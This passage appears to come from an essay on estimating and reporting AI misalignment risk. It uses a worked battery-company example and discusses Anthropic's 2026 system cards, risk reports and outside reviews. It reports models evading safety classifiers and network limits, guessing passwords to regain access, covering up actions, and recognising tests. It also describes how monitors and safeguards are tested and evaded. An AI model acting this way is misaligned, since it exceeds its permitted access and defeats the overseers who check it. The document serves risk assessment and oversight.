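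A more direct method is to put planted models through all the checks and count how many pass every one. If the checks were independent, about five of 40 planted models should pass. If 16 pass instead, the evaluator should multiply the starting odds by 16/40, which gives odds of 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of misalignment. Forty models is a small sample, so the true figure could reasonably be from 6% to 12%. Some of the planted models should be good at recognizing tests. Otherwise too few will pass, and the estimated chance of misalignment will be too low.

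The evaluator can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves. For example, engineers could search its training tasks for ones that rewarded cheating. Even an assistant that knew about the search couldn't change what the developer had rewarded.

### From the evidence to a decision

The 9% chance of misalignment is over the 5% limit, so the company can't call the assistant intent aligned. It can still ask whether the assistant is safe enough for the listed uses.

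For that, the evaluator needs two more estimates. One is the chance that a misaligned assistant would attempt serious harm during the year, which the evaluator puts at 20%. The other is the chance that an attempt would succeed. In an exercise, experts playing the part of a misaligned assistant got 10 out of 200 falsified results past the company's scientists, or 5%. The evaluator also allows a 2% chance that the safeguards have an undiscovered fault that would let any attempt through. An attempt would then succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02, or about 6.9%. The risk for the year is:

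0.09 × 0.20 × 0.069 ≈ 0.12%

This is below the limit of 0.2%. The company can approve the assistant for the listed uses for a year, while recording that nobody has shown it to be intent aligned.

The verdict should also include its weakest assumption, which is the 20% chance that a misaligned assistant would attempt serious harm this year. No experiment measured that figure. If it were 100%, the risk would be about 0.6%, three times the limit. The director should know that the approval depends on this guess, and may decide to pay for better safeguards.

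### When to reopen the verdict

The approval ends after a year, but some changes should end it sooner. Any further training might change the assistant's motives, even training meant to repair a fault. New tools or wider use can raise the risk even if the motives stay the same. Suppose the company lets the assistant run laboratory equipment, and scientists see fewer of its results. If this raises the assistant's chance of getting a falsified result past them from 5% to 20%, the risk for the year rises to about 0.4%, and the company must reconsider.

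The company should also reopen the verdict if it learns that some of the evidence was wrong, for example because the developer accidentally scored the chain of thought. Problems with related systems are another reason to reopen it, and they led Anthropic to change its own assessment in 2026.

### How Anthropic reached "very low" and "low"

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rated the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

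The argument relied largely on comparisons with other models. Anthropic had already given Claude Fable 5 the same rating, and it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. In two tests of its ability to evade safeguards, Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview.

These comparisons ultimately rely on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which said Anthropic did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the main risks, or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Comparing a new model with an old one saves a lot of work. But if the tests missed a hidden aim in Mythos Preview, similar tests could miss it in Opus 5, and the later rating would be wrong for the same reason.

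Anthropic also had direct evidence about Opus 5. Monitoring during training found nothing more worrying than in earlier models, although Opus 5 sometimes gave confident answers when it was unsure. In internal use, it tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, an intermediate version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think occasional actions like these, taken to finish a task, indicated significant risk.

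Opus 5 also showed elevated evaluation awareness, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic responded mainly by auditing the model in real sandboxes with its own code, using real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. Anthropic thought evaluation awareness was unlikely to have significantly affected its conclusions. Realistic tests are the right remedy because they target evaluation awareness, which could undermine several lines of evidence at once.

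In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, kept the rating at "low".

Opus 5.5 therefore has a worse rating than Opus 5, even though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit. The two are consistent because a risk rating should depend on how much people trust the tests as well as on the scores.

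### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no misconduct is weak evidence of its absence if a model can hide it.

Another claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. "Pervasive" here means that it would affect a model's behavior generally and not just in certain contexts. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments:

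| Source of evidence | How likely Anthropic thinks such misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any one of the four arguments supports alone, which is reasonable only if the arguments are at least partly independent. I doubt that the first and last are independent of each other. What Anthropic knows about its earlier models comes partly from earlier assessments, so if its models have been recognizing these tests for some time, both arguments become weaker. The evidence about training is probably more independent.

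Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists among its limitations that the model may be more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes, or may have stronger covert capabilities. Either would weaken several of the report's arguments at once. The report separately argues that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it had limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

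### Why low risk isn't intent alignment

These ratings estimate the risk of harm. For Opus 5, Anthropic estimated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would substantially enable "significantly harmful outcomes". It can therefore give a low rating to a model that it knows is sometimes misaligned. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions actively covered up what they had done. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

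Safeguards also count toward the rating. Several claims in the August report are that harm from misalignment is likely to be mitigated, which could be true even if the model had quite bad motives. The 0.12% risk for the battery company's assistant likewise depends heavily on the scientists who check its work.

Guessing the passwords did little harm, but to decide whether Opus 5 was intent aligned, a judge would have to determine whether the model had enough information to realize that its operator would object. Anthropic could rate the risk without determining this. If the model had that information and could have stopped to ask for help, the act was misaligned under the Codex conditions. If it reasonably thought it was allowed to log back in, it made an honest mistake.

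A developer can also withhold a model without determining its motives. Suppose a model sometimes exceeds its authorized scope in internal tests. It might do so because it misunderstands the limits or because it disregards them. The two problems need different fixes, but either is a good reason not to release the model.

### Deciding before training

By the time a company decides whether to release a model publicly, people inside the company are already using it. Delaney and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An evaluator who waits for the public release will miss the period when the model may have the most access to the developer's own systems.

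One answer is to require a safety case earlier, during development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, and holds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

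Before a training run, there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to argue from the training tasks, the behavior of similar models and the security of the computers the model will act on. It should also decide in advance which results would stop the run. For example, it could pause if the model is caught hiding a cheat from its monitors, and restart only after people outside the training team have reviewed the cause. If the developer waits until the results are in to decide, with a deadline approaching and most of the money spent, it will be under pressure to continue.

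### Who should judge

The developer knows the most about a system but also has the most to gain from a favorable verdict. The battery company has less at stake and can test the assistant on its own work, but it needs the developer's help to examine activations or training records. Without that help, it has only one of its three lines of evidence, and its estimate of the chance of misalignment stays at 11%.

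Outside evaluators can help if they have enough access and freedom. METR's review of the August report was limited in both respects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback.

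Reviewers who see only a report can find weak reasoning in it, but they can't tell what the developer left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst of it. Readers outside the company have little choice but to assume the same.

Anthropic has tried other review arrangements. It let METR and an internal stress-testing team read all the redacted text in its *2025 pilot risk report* and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators. Those terms describe more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had, and they expect different terms in the future.

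A truly independent evaluator would choose which records to inspect, run tests the developer hasn't seen, and publish the results without needing the developer's permission. The developer could still ask the evaluator to withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as the evaluator can tell readers whether the missing details affect the conclusion.

Anthropic also had Claude review its August assessment. Claude's approval shouldn't count as a separate line of evidence, because a model from the same series could share the fault under investigation.

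The final decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the system's use, in this example the research director. But a regulator could set the 0.2% limit on behalf of the people who buy the batteries and require the company to show how it arrived at 0.12%.

### Reporting evidence of motive

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they begin using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They organize the evidence about AI misbehavior under three headings:

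- **Means** covers what the model is able to do, including whether it can reason covertly.
- **Motive** covers what it seems inclined to do.
- **Opportunity** covers its permissions, the systems that monitor it and tests of whether the safeguards would hold.

In the battery example, motive accounts for the 9% chance of misalignment and most of the guess about whether the assistant would act on it. Means and opportunity account for the 6.9% chance that an attempt would succeed. Reporting these separately shows readers whether a low overall risk comes from evidence of good motives or from strong safeguards. If it comes from safeguards, readers know to reassess the risk when the developer relaxes them.

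According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to describe their plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans, so a developer could comply while disclosing little about a model's motives.

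Delaney and colleagues offer their guide as a common standard that would let outsiders compare companies. For this to work, a developer would have to publish both how often its tests catch planted models and the results for the real model. It should also report how many planted models got past every test, because the success rates of individual tests don't show whether they miss the same models.
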